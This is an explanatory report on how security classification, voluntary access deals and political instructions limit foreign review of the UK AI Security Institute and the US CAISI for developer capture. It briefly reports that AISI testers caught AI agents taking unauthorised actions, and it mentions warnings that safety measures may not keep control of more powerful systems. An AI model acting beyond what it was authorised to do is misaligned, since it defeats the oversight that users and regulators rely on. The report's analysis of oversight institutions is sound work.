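# National security classification as a barrier to foreign review of AI institutes

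## What a foreign review would examine, and how official secrecy works

Classification is a government's formal decision that disclosing a piece of information would damage national security, and it limits who may hold that information. Armies and intelligence services have long worked under such limits. The limits now also affect the public institutes that test advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, because these institutes work with defence and intelligence agencies on dangers such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons. One proposed check is to have experts from other countries review whether such an institute judges AI companies fairly. The reviewers would have to read the institute's records, and a foreigner may not read a classified record without permission from the government that controls it.

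The UK government opened the older of the two institutes in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Its founding document, the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of building a body of evidence on the risks of advanced AI for policymakers in Britain and abroad. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary at the time of the renaming, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He listed the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the National Cyber Security Centre and the wider national security community as its partners.

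Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. It began in February 2024 as the US AI Safety Institute, later became CAISI, and was renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. Its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include leading "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security and coordinating with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), put its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. In October 2026 the British government announced a further £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against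 AI risks*.

Both institutes test models that they neither build nor own. A developer gives the testers access, often before the public release, and they try to find out what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. In April 2026, for example, AISI put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model through a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it, according to the technology site TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The testers then usually tell the developer what they found. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the first American agreements as memoranda without legal force that gave the institute access to the two companies' models before and after release. The institute planned to send the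 companies safety feedback. AISI's work on safeguards is meant both to inform governments about risk and to help the leading developers make their systems more secure, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

### Why dependence on developers is a worry

No law obliges a company to give AISI access to a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that the institute relies on the companies' goodwill and that only legislation would change this. British ministers have not ruled out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* states that the American arrangement is also voluntary.

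Events in September 2026 showed how quickly AISI could lose access that depended on goodwill. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, though comparable American organisations did get access, according to a Financial Times report that TNW relayed but could not verify. Later that month the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior official's reason for the request, which began "they're American companies". Access returned after 17 days. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when a journalist asked the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether the settlement would last, he said "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Because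 a government restricted access in the second episode, it is good evidence of AISI's dependence but only indirect evidence of companies' influence.

The worry is that this influence leads to developer capture, in which an institute serves the interests of the AI companies it tests instead of the public. This can happen without bribes or orders. An institute whose standing depends on early access to models has a reason to keep the companies content, and its staff know it. A tester drafting a harsh finding can guess that the company might delay or withhold its next model. The tester may then soften the wording slightly or drop an awkward test for lack of time.

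*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise says that independent evaluation of AI in general depends on the goodwill of a few very valuable companies, which exposes it to capture. It also mentions tension over the publication of findings. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates AISI's accountability "adequate" because the institute publishes evaluation reports and gives away its testing software, even though its access is entirely at the companies' discretion and members of Parliament have questioned its independence. AISI has also made findings unfavourable to the companies. In August 2026 its testers caught AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from both OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory. This is evidence against the crudest kind of capture, but much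 weaker evidence against milder kinds, because readers of the published findings can't tell whether others were softened or dropped.

The American evidence is ambiguous in a different way. Critics who spoke to the Associated Press fear that closer ties to the White House could lead CAISI to alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers for more money and support for the institute, and Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* describes the company's talks with officials about preserving CAISI's power. OpenAI may have been defending a competent civilian tester against security officials who might hold up its releases for poor reasons, or it may have been defending the examiner it finds most comfortable. The lobbying is consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing them would require seeing how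 CAISI treats OpenAI's models out of public view.

### What a foreign review would look like

Foreign review here means that experts from other countries examine a national institute, either on their own or under an international body, and produce a report. The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs roughly similar visits for nuclear security through a service called IPPAS.

Suppose AISI agrees to host six experts from Canada, Japan and Kenya for two weeks. Before they travel, the team and the host agree on a few questions: whether a company can influence which tests AISI runs, whether a company's comment has ever changed a finding and why, and who decides that a result stays unpublished. On arrival, the team picks four models that AISI tested in the past year and follows each through the files, from the agreement with the developer to the final report. Suppose they find an early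 draft stating that a model gave substantial help with a cyber-attack, and a final version that calls the help "limited" after the developer objected. The team interviews the tester to find out why. The developer may have spotted a flaw in the test, in which case the change was a correction and the process worked as it should. It is also possible that nobody can give a technical reason. The team writes up its findings, the host checks the draft for factual errors and secrets, and the team then issues the report with recommendations.

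Foreign reviewers have an advantage because they do not owe their careers or budgets to the host government and have less reason to want its companies to win. But their own governments have interests too. CAISI's official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and some people in Washington would doubt the impartiality of a team sent by some of those governments. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organisation, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. TNW writes that, on this view, even a British-led network of testing institutes could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

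The literature offers a proposal rather than an example of such a review. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules for the most advanced AI. It would grow out of the existing network of institutes and start monitoring compliance only in the fourth of five phases. As an incentive, states without a certified national regime could not import the most advanced chips. However, the agency would assure governments that nobody is conducting insecure or secret training runs, and a country could pass that examination even if its institute were far too friendly to the country's AI developers.

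The closest established practice to foreign review is joint testing, in which institutes from several countries try out tests on AI models together. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists one such exercise, on agents, in its bibliography. These exercises study the model and the method of testing it, but not the host institute's dealings with the developer. Neither NIST's list of CAISI's tasks nor Kyle's letter about AISI provides for visiting reviewers. Foreign review of an AI institute is best treated as an idea that still lacks a documented example, though a government could have hosted a review without announcing it.

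### The records a reviewer would ask for

A team that wanted to judge an institute's independence, as opposed to its technical skill, would need eight kinds of record.

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Charter and budget | Whom the institute has to serve, and who could starve it of money. |
| Staff interests and job moves | Whether the people who judge a company used to work for it, own a stake in it or hope to join it. |
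| Agreements with developers | What the institute promised in return for access, for instance a right for the company to read reports before publication. |
| Test plans | Whether a developer could narrow, delay or remove a test before it ran. |
| Test results | What the testers found before anyone edited their account of it. |
| Drafts with developers' comments | Which passages changed after a company objected, and whether the objection was a technical one. |
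| Decisions to publish or withhold | Who kept a finding from the public, and on what ground. |
| Advice to ministers | Whether ministers heard the same warnings that the testers wrote down. |

Some of what a reviewer would examine is already public. CAISI's charter makes it both the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government and the industry's examiner, and a reviewer can see without a clearance that these roles conflict. The AI Security Institute publishes short biographies of its leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI and also advises the Prime Minister on AI. Its chief scientist and its research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor. Such backgrounds are hard to avoid while so many of the people who know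 how to test these models learned to do so at AI companies. A biography is not enough to answer more pointed questions, such as who holds shares in which companies, or whether a former employee of a company steps aside when its model is tested.

Other records have become harder to see. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft to test their models, then removed the details from its website within a week. Reuters found no clear reason for the deletion, according to its report in CNA's *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Six months later the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to produce key documents on its voluntary testing framework. The office had reached an agreement over the documents with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project after a freedom-of-information lawsuit,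 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. CAISI has also stopped publishing its evaluations. In Britain a member of Parliament asked in January 2026 which companies besides Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to their newest models. The government began its reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by saying that it gives no "running commentary on models being tested".

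A reviewer would probably learn the most from the drafts with developers' comments and the advice to ministers, because influence shows in the changes between versions of a text. These are also the records that officials in any field are least inclined to show. But a reviewer cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a record is classified, and that matters a great deal when the reviewer is foreign.

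### Classified, cleared, confidential

Most parts of official secrecy have a counterpart in an ordinary doctors' surgery. A surgery keeps patients' files locked because disclosing them would do harm, and a government classifies documents for a similar reason, to protect national security. A surgery also checks a new nurse's background before giving her access to the files. A government runs similar checks before granting a security clearance, which is a finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a given level.

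Under the need-to-know rule, a person with a security clearance sees only what a particular task requires, much as a nurse opens only the files of the patients she is treating. Governments also apply a rule called originator control, or the third-party rule, to information they receive from one another. The government that receives the information may not pass it on without the consent of the government that supplied it.

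A foreign reviewer's security clearance from her own government does not by itself give her access to the host government's classified files. The host must decide whether she may see a particular file, which is called a foreign disclosure decision. It helps if the two governments have a security agreement, in which they promise to protect each other's classified information and accept each other's clearances. Even then, the host cannot show her information it received from another government unless that government agrees.

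The comparison fails in one respect, because a patient's file is confidential but not classified. Information is merely confidential when a contract, a privacy law or office custom keeps it from outsiders for some reason other than national security. Examples include a developer's unpublished account of how its safeguards work, an employee's list of shareholdings and a civil servant's unfinished draft. (Confusingly, the United States also calls its lowest level of classified information "Confidential".) The practical difference is who can lift the restriction. A developer can let a reviewer read its trade secrets, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and an employee can agree to show her shareholdings. Once a government has classified a test result, the developer's consent is no longer enough, even though the result concerns the developer's own product.

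One test report can contain both classified information and trade secrets. The exact method by which testers got a model to help with a weapon might be classified, the developer's description of the filter that failed might be a trade secret, and the number of attempts might be neither. CAISI describes its evaluations as unclassified, so unless officials later classified the results, it would need another reason to withhold them from a foreign reviewer, such as a promise of confidentiality to the developer.

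## How the British and American institutes became security bodies

CAISI's mandate to run "unclassified evaluations" dates from June 2025. A year later President Trump ordered a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber-attacks, and that same month CAISI was reportedly told to stop publishing its assessments. AISI had already put "security" in its name in February 2025, and it still publishes. An institute's name is therefore a poor guide to what outsiders may read, and the two histories are easier to compare by looking at the names, the people and the publications separately.

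### The names

Peter Kyle announced AISI's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He promised in the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, added that it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better matched the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He said these did not include bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his department dealt with.

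The promise was not quite accurate even on the day it was made, because Kyle used the same announcement to set up a new team on criminal misuse of AI. In his letter to a parliamentary committee, he also said he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether open (free for anyone to download and run) or closed. He pointed to a clear rise over the previous 18 months in the AI abilities that matter most for national security, which implied that the models had changed more than the institute had.

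The American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025 without adding "security". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security", but the mandate he issued was mostly about national security. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI, as the institute was now called, was to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Much of this continued existing work. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged the body's primary role to be "more or less the same" as before.

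CAISI became CAISSI, its third name, because of a change in government vocabulary. The renaming did not itself make any of the institute's open records secret. In September 2026 Trump signed order 14434, which told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new term covers the same technologies as the old one, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*, and the order requires no changes to regulations, contracts or grants, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office under the same policy. The Marine Corps told its personnel that security and privacy rules had not changed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

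### Staff and partners

Most of AISI's security partners were not new in 2025 either. The press release presented work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research organisation, as about to start. Ten days later, Kyle's letter described AISI's scientists as already working closely with Dstl on what advanced AI can do in sciences that have both civilian and military uses. The letter also described work with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, as already under way. The clear addition was the criminal misuse team, a joint effort with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team's subjects include the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

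The press release also announced an agreement between the government and Anthropic, one of the companies whose models AISI tests, on using AI in public services and to support economic growth. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, commented favorably on both the agreement and the institute. The government was thus seeking Anthropic as a partner for growth while its own institute tested the company's models. This doesn't show that AISI went easy on Anthropic, but a foreign reviewer could start asking about this overlap from the press release alone.

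The strongest sign of a turn towards the intelligence world was a change of director. In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, became interim director of AISI, replacing Oliver Ilott, who had been promoted within the department that houses it. *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, published by the news site Transformer, reports that AISI confirmed the appointment only after Transformer had asked about it. Transformer expected the appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies, which seems reasonable, though there is no public sign that Beaumont restricted access to anything that had been open. By September 2026 Henry de Zoete was writing to Parliament as director, and on 30 November he and Burnikell signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) as the institute's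 two directors.

In the United States the security agencies arrived while the institute still had "safety" in its name and Joe Biden was still president. In November 2024 it set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. The first members, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, were:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the American counterpart of GCHQ;
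- the Energy Department, along with ten national laboratories that belong to it;
- Homeland Security, whose cybersecurity agency, CISA, also took part;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The institute chaired the group, which was to develop test methods and carry out joint risk assessments. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The group was announced as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of the international network of AI safety institutes. The Commerce Department evidently saw no contradiction between working with the NSA and working with foreign institutes.

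On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that "support testing in classified environments". CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements. Developers often provide models with their safeguards reduced or removed, and evaluators from other agencies may join the tests. Classified environments could help because testers may need secret government information to check whether a model's advice on a weapon would work. As announced, the agreements allow classified testing but do not require it. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, but the announcement does not give the number conducted in classified environments.

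CAISI's leadership meanwhile became unstable. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. Around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage CAISI. This comes from an unnamed senior Commerce official, via The Information and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In October 2026 an unnamed White House official told The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report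 to Kratsios and Cairncross.

The Associated Press reported something similar on 8 November, as ABC News relates. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity, said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two reports agree on the direction of the change, although neither relies on a document or a named witness. The more obvious shift is from a technical agency towards the president's own staff, rather than a simple takeover by the security services, since Kratsios is a science adviser. Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought this could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

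### The order of 2 June 2026

The clearest legal change in Britain or the United States is section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to set up a "classified benchmarking process" and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarking process measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a company can ask the government whether a model it is still building will count as covered. If so, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, with protections for the company's trade secrets. The order rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model.

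The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, is only one of the parties that the three agencies must consult about the design. The director of the NSA decides whether a model crosses the threshold. The order lists the people he must consult, including the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA, but not NIST or CAISI. Some officials complained to the Wall Street Journal, in a story carried by Hindustan Times, that the order had given a new group the work CAISI was already doing. But Transformer reported in July that CAISI would probably have an important part in the voluntary standards, and Reuters still described it in October as playing a role in the testing framework.

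A foreign reviewer looking for developer capture would want to examine this threshold. Suppose a company's model scores just above the draft threshold, and the company argues that one of the tests is unrealistic. The agencies drop the test, the model falls below the threshold, and the company avoids a month of government scrutiny. The company may have been right about the test, but to find out, a reviewer would need the test, the scores and the correspondence. At least the first two belong to a process that the order makes classified. The agencies may share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate", but the order does not mention foreign governments or their experts.

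The classified process covers only cyber capabilities. Section 3 does not mention biological weapons, chemical weapons or AI systems that evade human control, and it does not classify any work CAISI had already done.

It also describes only the benchmarking process as classified, not the framework for developers. Even so, the White House said in August that it had discussed a framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish the details, according to a Semafor columnist. It later refused a request for documents about the framework. The companies being examined therefore know more about the terms than the public does. This is not sinister in itself, because companies need to know what they are agreeing to, but outsiders cannot check whether the companies also helped to write the terms.

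### What each institute still publishes

At least five of AISI's evaluations have become public under its new name, the AI Security Institute. One covered the simulated network attack by Anthropic's Mythos preview in April 2026, and another covered the unauthorised actions by AI agents that its testers caught in August. The institute's home page features two more. One is a large experimental study of how AI models persuade people, published in *Science*. The other compares open and closed models on cyber tasks, and found that recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

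The fifth came out on 1 December 2026. AISI had spent five months building a simulated company network called "Zero Energy", which its staff considered their hardest cyber test. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, both broke through it, and it was beaten the first time AISI used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 worth of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks. AISI said the result showed the minimum the models can do and admitted that the speed of progress had surprised it.

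The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the result by publicly urging organisations to review their defences at once and warning that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. In this case, a close partnership with an intelligence agency gave a finding a larger audience. The case is weaker evidence about capture, because a developer can easily accept a finding that its model is the most capable yet, and OpenAI could reply that customers get a version with stricter safeguards. A finding that a company had ignored a warning, or that its safeguards did not work as advertised, would be a harder test of AISI's independence.

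AISI has also published material other than test results. Daws (2026) reported on its October technical guidance in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*. In a letter of 30 November, AISI's directors warned the Prime Minister that AI systems which help to build their successors could speed up progress considerably in 2027, and that there is no reliable evidence that existing safety measures would keep control of more powerful systems. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, the directors acknowledge in the letter that much of the underlying data came from the developers' internal estimates. Advice to ministers is one of the records a foreign reviewer would most like to see, and this letter is a public example, although the directors meant the public to read it.

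Kyle's claim that the work "won't change" therefore holds up fairly well where outsiders can check it. AISI still published on its most sensitive subjects after the name change, and the persuasion study is not closely related to weapons or hacking. Outsiders can't check the claim against the tests that AISI keeps private.

CAISI also used to publish. In autumn 2025 it issued a report comparing the Chinese company DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* singles out the report as notable. The June 2025 mandate was already in force when the report came out, so neither the new name nor the closer ties to the intelligence agencies had stopped the institute from publishing.

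The change came with two instructions, in May and June 2026. The first concerned the announcement of the May agreements. The Commerce Department removed this announcement from its website within a week. The link later led to CAISI's site, according to a Reuters report that ARY News carried. The Wall Street Journal's sources said that White House officials had told CAISI to take the announcement down while work on the executive order continued. The terms remain public in NIST's version of the announcement.

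The second instruction was broader. In June, administration officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the order took effect, again according to unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. They said CAISI was still testing models internally and working with other agencies. There is much stronger evidence that publication did stop. Members of Congress began asking about it in August, and the Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research. The order's 60-day deadline passed on 1 August, so the pause, which officials had reportedly tied to putting the order into effect, lasted at least three months beyond it.

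An informal instruction was enough because no statute sets out what CAISI must do. In June 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would put the institute into law and give it $20 million a year, twice its current appropriation, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer argues that such a law would help insulate CAISI from political influence.

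Findings can also reach the public through the developers, who publish long technical documents called system cards when they release a model. In July Transformer compared several of these. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models listed multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This may be partly because CAISI has a far smaller budget and had less than a third of AISI's staff. CAISI may also have found weaknesses that the companies did not mention. Because the company decides what goes into the card, system cards are a poor substitute for an institute's own reports if the worry is that companies have too much say.

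### The September dispute over AISI's access

AISI needs models to test in order to publish, and in September 2026 the American government interrupted its access to them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that Anthropic first withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, on the ground that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". Kelly quotes a letter in which De Zoete acknowledged the gap to Parliament's Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete stressed that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release and still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

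On 24 September, Politico first reported the White House's request to OpenAI and Anthropic. Its sources were one person familiar with the matter and one senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg, so the request is better supported than most of what is known about CAISI's instructions.

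The government's stated reason was that it wanted to make American systems secure before foreign partners received the models. The senior official also claimed that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra looks like a counterexample, unless American testers had finished with that model first. The request did fit an existing pattern of restricting access to American models by nationality. Earlier in 2026, the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, a measure Transformer describes as an export control.

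On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its restriction on AISI and that developers could again share models with the institute before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published the next day, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not responded to Reuters. OpenAI provided better evidence of the reversal when the Zero Energy results came out, confirming that AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI's whole way of working, which centres on early access, has come under threat. An expert from a third country reviewing AISI's tests would have an even weaker claim to access an American model than AISI has.

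### Which closures came from classification

Much of what an outsider can't see, or for a time couldn't, has a documented or reported cause.

| What outsiders lost | Immediate cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|
| The new American cyber benchmarks and their results | Classification | The text of the order of 2 June 2026 |
| The Commerce Department's page on the May 2026 agreements | Political instruction | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal; Reuters confirmed the removal but found no reason |
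| CAISI's assessments of models | Political instruction | Unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal; the halt itself is well established |
| The American testing framework | White House decision not to publish | The White House's own account, reported by Semafor |
| AISI's early access to some American models, until October 2026 | Political request to the developers | Unnamed American officials and a British official |
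| The list of models AISI is testing | British government policy of giving no running commentary | The government's reply to a member of Parliament |

Only the first of these closures clearly results from classification, and it covers the newest kind of work. None resulted from a change of name alone. AISI published some of its most alarming results after "security" replaced "safety" in its name, and CAISI published its DeepSeek report after dropping "safety" from its name.

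The halt to CAISI's assessments is the hardest to explain. Officials may have wanted time to decide which kinds of result belonged in the new classified process, in which case the instruction was a first step towards classification. They may equally have wanted control over what a rival office told the public. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model testing, which favours the second explanation. Officials may also have had both motives, and nothing published so far settles the question.

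A subtler argument is that security language makes later closures easier even if it closes nothing by itself. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal policy institute, made a version of this argument to the Associated Press. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now leads the White House's Super Intelligence Force, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer is a member. Toh thinks these appointments show the administration framing model safety as a national security matter that calls for executive discretion and secrecy, according to the AP's story in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. He seems right to focus on who holds power. AISI kept publishing with a former GCHQ official in charge, so a leader's security background does not have to stop an institute from publishing. But AISI's ministers wanted its findings made public, while CAISI's superiors in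 the White House apparently did not want the same for CAISI's findings.

The cause matters to a foreign reviewer because it determines who can undo the closure. The White House restored AISI's access within three weeks by reversing its decision, and it could let CAISI resume publishing its unclassified assessments just as quickly. But even a sympathetic official would have to follow the formal rules on who may see classified information before sharing results from the NSA's benchmarking process.

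## The rules that decide what a foreign reviewer may see

When a foreign expert asks CAISI or AISI for a record, different officials usually decide questions of classification, clearance, need to know, foreign disclosure and any security agreement between the two governments, in that order. She avoids these steps if the record is unclassified, but a company, an employee or a minister may still refuse to let her read it.

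### Whether the record is classified

The American rules, which are still in force, come from the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which President Obama signed that December. The director of the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises classification across the federal government, cited the order as the source of the rules in August 2026, in the office's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026). Trump's order of 2 June 2026 created a classified process for cyber tests but did not change the definition of a secret.

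An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. She must have formal authority to classify. The government must own, control or have produced the information. The information must concern one of eight listed subjects, and she must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The subjects include scientific and technological matters related to national security, weaknesses in important systems, and weapons of mass destruction. Many of CAISI's test results would qualify if an official thought disclosing them would be harmful. A company's private notes on its own model usually would not, because the government doesn't control them.

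*EO 13526* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010) sets the classification level by the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Top Secret requires "exceptionally grave damage", Secret requires "serious damage", and Confidential requires only damage. American officials also mark each paragraph separately, so a test report can have a Secret page on the method of attack and an unclassified page on how often the attack worked.

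Two provisions limit what officials may classify, but a reviewer who suspects developer capture would struggle to use either. The first bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, to spare an organisation embarrassment, or to restrain competition. This is hard to apply from outside. Suppose CAISI softened a finding to please a company, and the paragraph containing it also described a working attack. An official could properly classify the paragraph because of the attack, and a reviewer who had never read it could not tell whether avoiding embarrassment was also a motive. The second provision requires officials to leave information unclassified if there is significant doubt about the need to classify it, but it creates no rights that a court could enforce, according to the text published by the White House.

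American law offers a way to challenge a classification. A member of the public can ask an agency to review a specific document for release and can eventually appeal to a panel of senior officials, whose rulings bind the whole government unless the president overturns them. But according to ISOO, the panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them filed because an agency had missed its deadline. The process is too slow to help a team visiting Washington for two weeks.

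Britain has no equivalent order, and the Cabinet Office sets the rules in its Government Security Classifications Policy. The three levels are OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET, and nearly all government paperwork is OFFICIAL. Staff add the word SENSITIVE to OFFICIAL documents that need more careful handling. An OFFICIAL marking on an AISI report does not record a decision that disclosure would damage national security, so the report is not classified in the sense that matters for a foreign review. A reviewer should ask for the marking before drawing strong conclusions from a refusal.

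### Whether a foreigner can hold a clearance

American rules bar foreign reviewers from classified information almost entirely. Under the order on access, reproduced in the White House's *Access to Classified Information*, an employee needs both a finding of eligibility and a need to know. Only US citizens can be eligible, as ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* explains. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which runs most American vetting, also states in *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* that non-citizens do not qualify.

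The exception is a limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen see classified information up to the Secret level for one programme or project only. It is not a clearance, and the government cancels it when the project ends. Under the access order, the person may see nothing above the level that the United States would release to their home country. The government must also be able to investigate the previous ten years of the person's life.

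The authorization is meant for people whom the government wants to put to work, not for a visiting reviewer who needs a small set of files for a short time. A Defense Department checklist, in the copy published by STIG Viewer (2025), reserves it for non-citizens with a rare skill that a particular defence project urgently needs and that no available citizen can supply. It also rules out anyone who represents a foreign government "or other entity". A British official sent to examine CAISI would fail that condition, and a professor working for an international review body might fail it too.

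Britain puts more weight on residence than on nationality, though some posts are open only to British nationals. United Kingdom Security Vetting, the government's vetting agency, normally expects three years of residence in the country for a Counter-Terrorist Check, five for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. These periods are guidelines meant to give investigators enough history to check. Security Check is the usual clearance for regular work with SECRET material, and Developed Vetting is for people who regularly see TOP SECRET material without supervision. Individuals cannot apply for clearance themselves and need a government body or an approved company to sponsor them.

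AISI could sponsor a Security Check for an Indian computer scientist who has lived in London for twelve years, and she might well pass. If she had spent those years in Boston without becoming a US citizen, CAISI could not get her a clearance. A professor visiting from Delhi for a fortnight is unlikely to get a clearance in either country.

Visiting officials normally avoid these obstacles because their own government, rather than the host, has vetted them. It sends the host an assurance that they hold a clearance at the right level. Whether the host accepts the assurance depends on the agreements between the two governments.

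### Need to know, and permission to release

Under the need-to-know rule, someone must decide what a review of independence involves. A team that wants to know whether a company got a test dropped needs the test plan, the later version without the test, and the correspondence in between. It probably does not need the exact instructions that made a model write attack code. A host acting in good faith could remove those instructions with little damage to the review, but a host acting in bad faith could use the same rule to decide that reviewers of "governance" do not need to see any test at all. The best protection is to name the types of record reviewers will see in the terms of the visit, before anyone travels.

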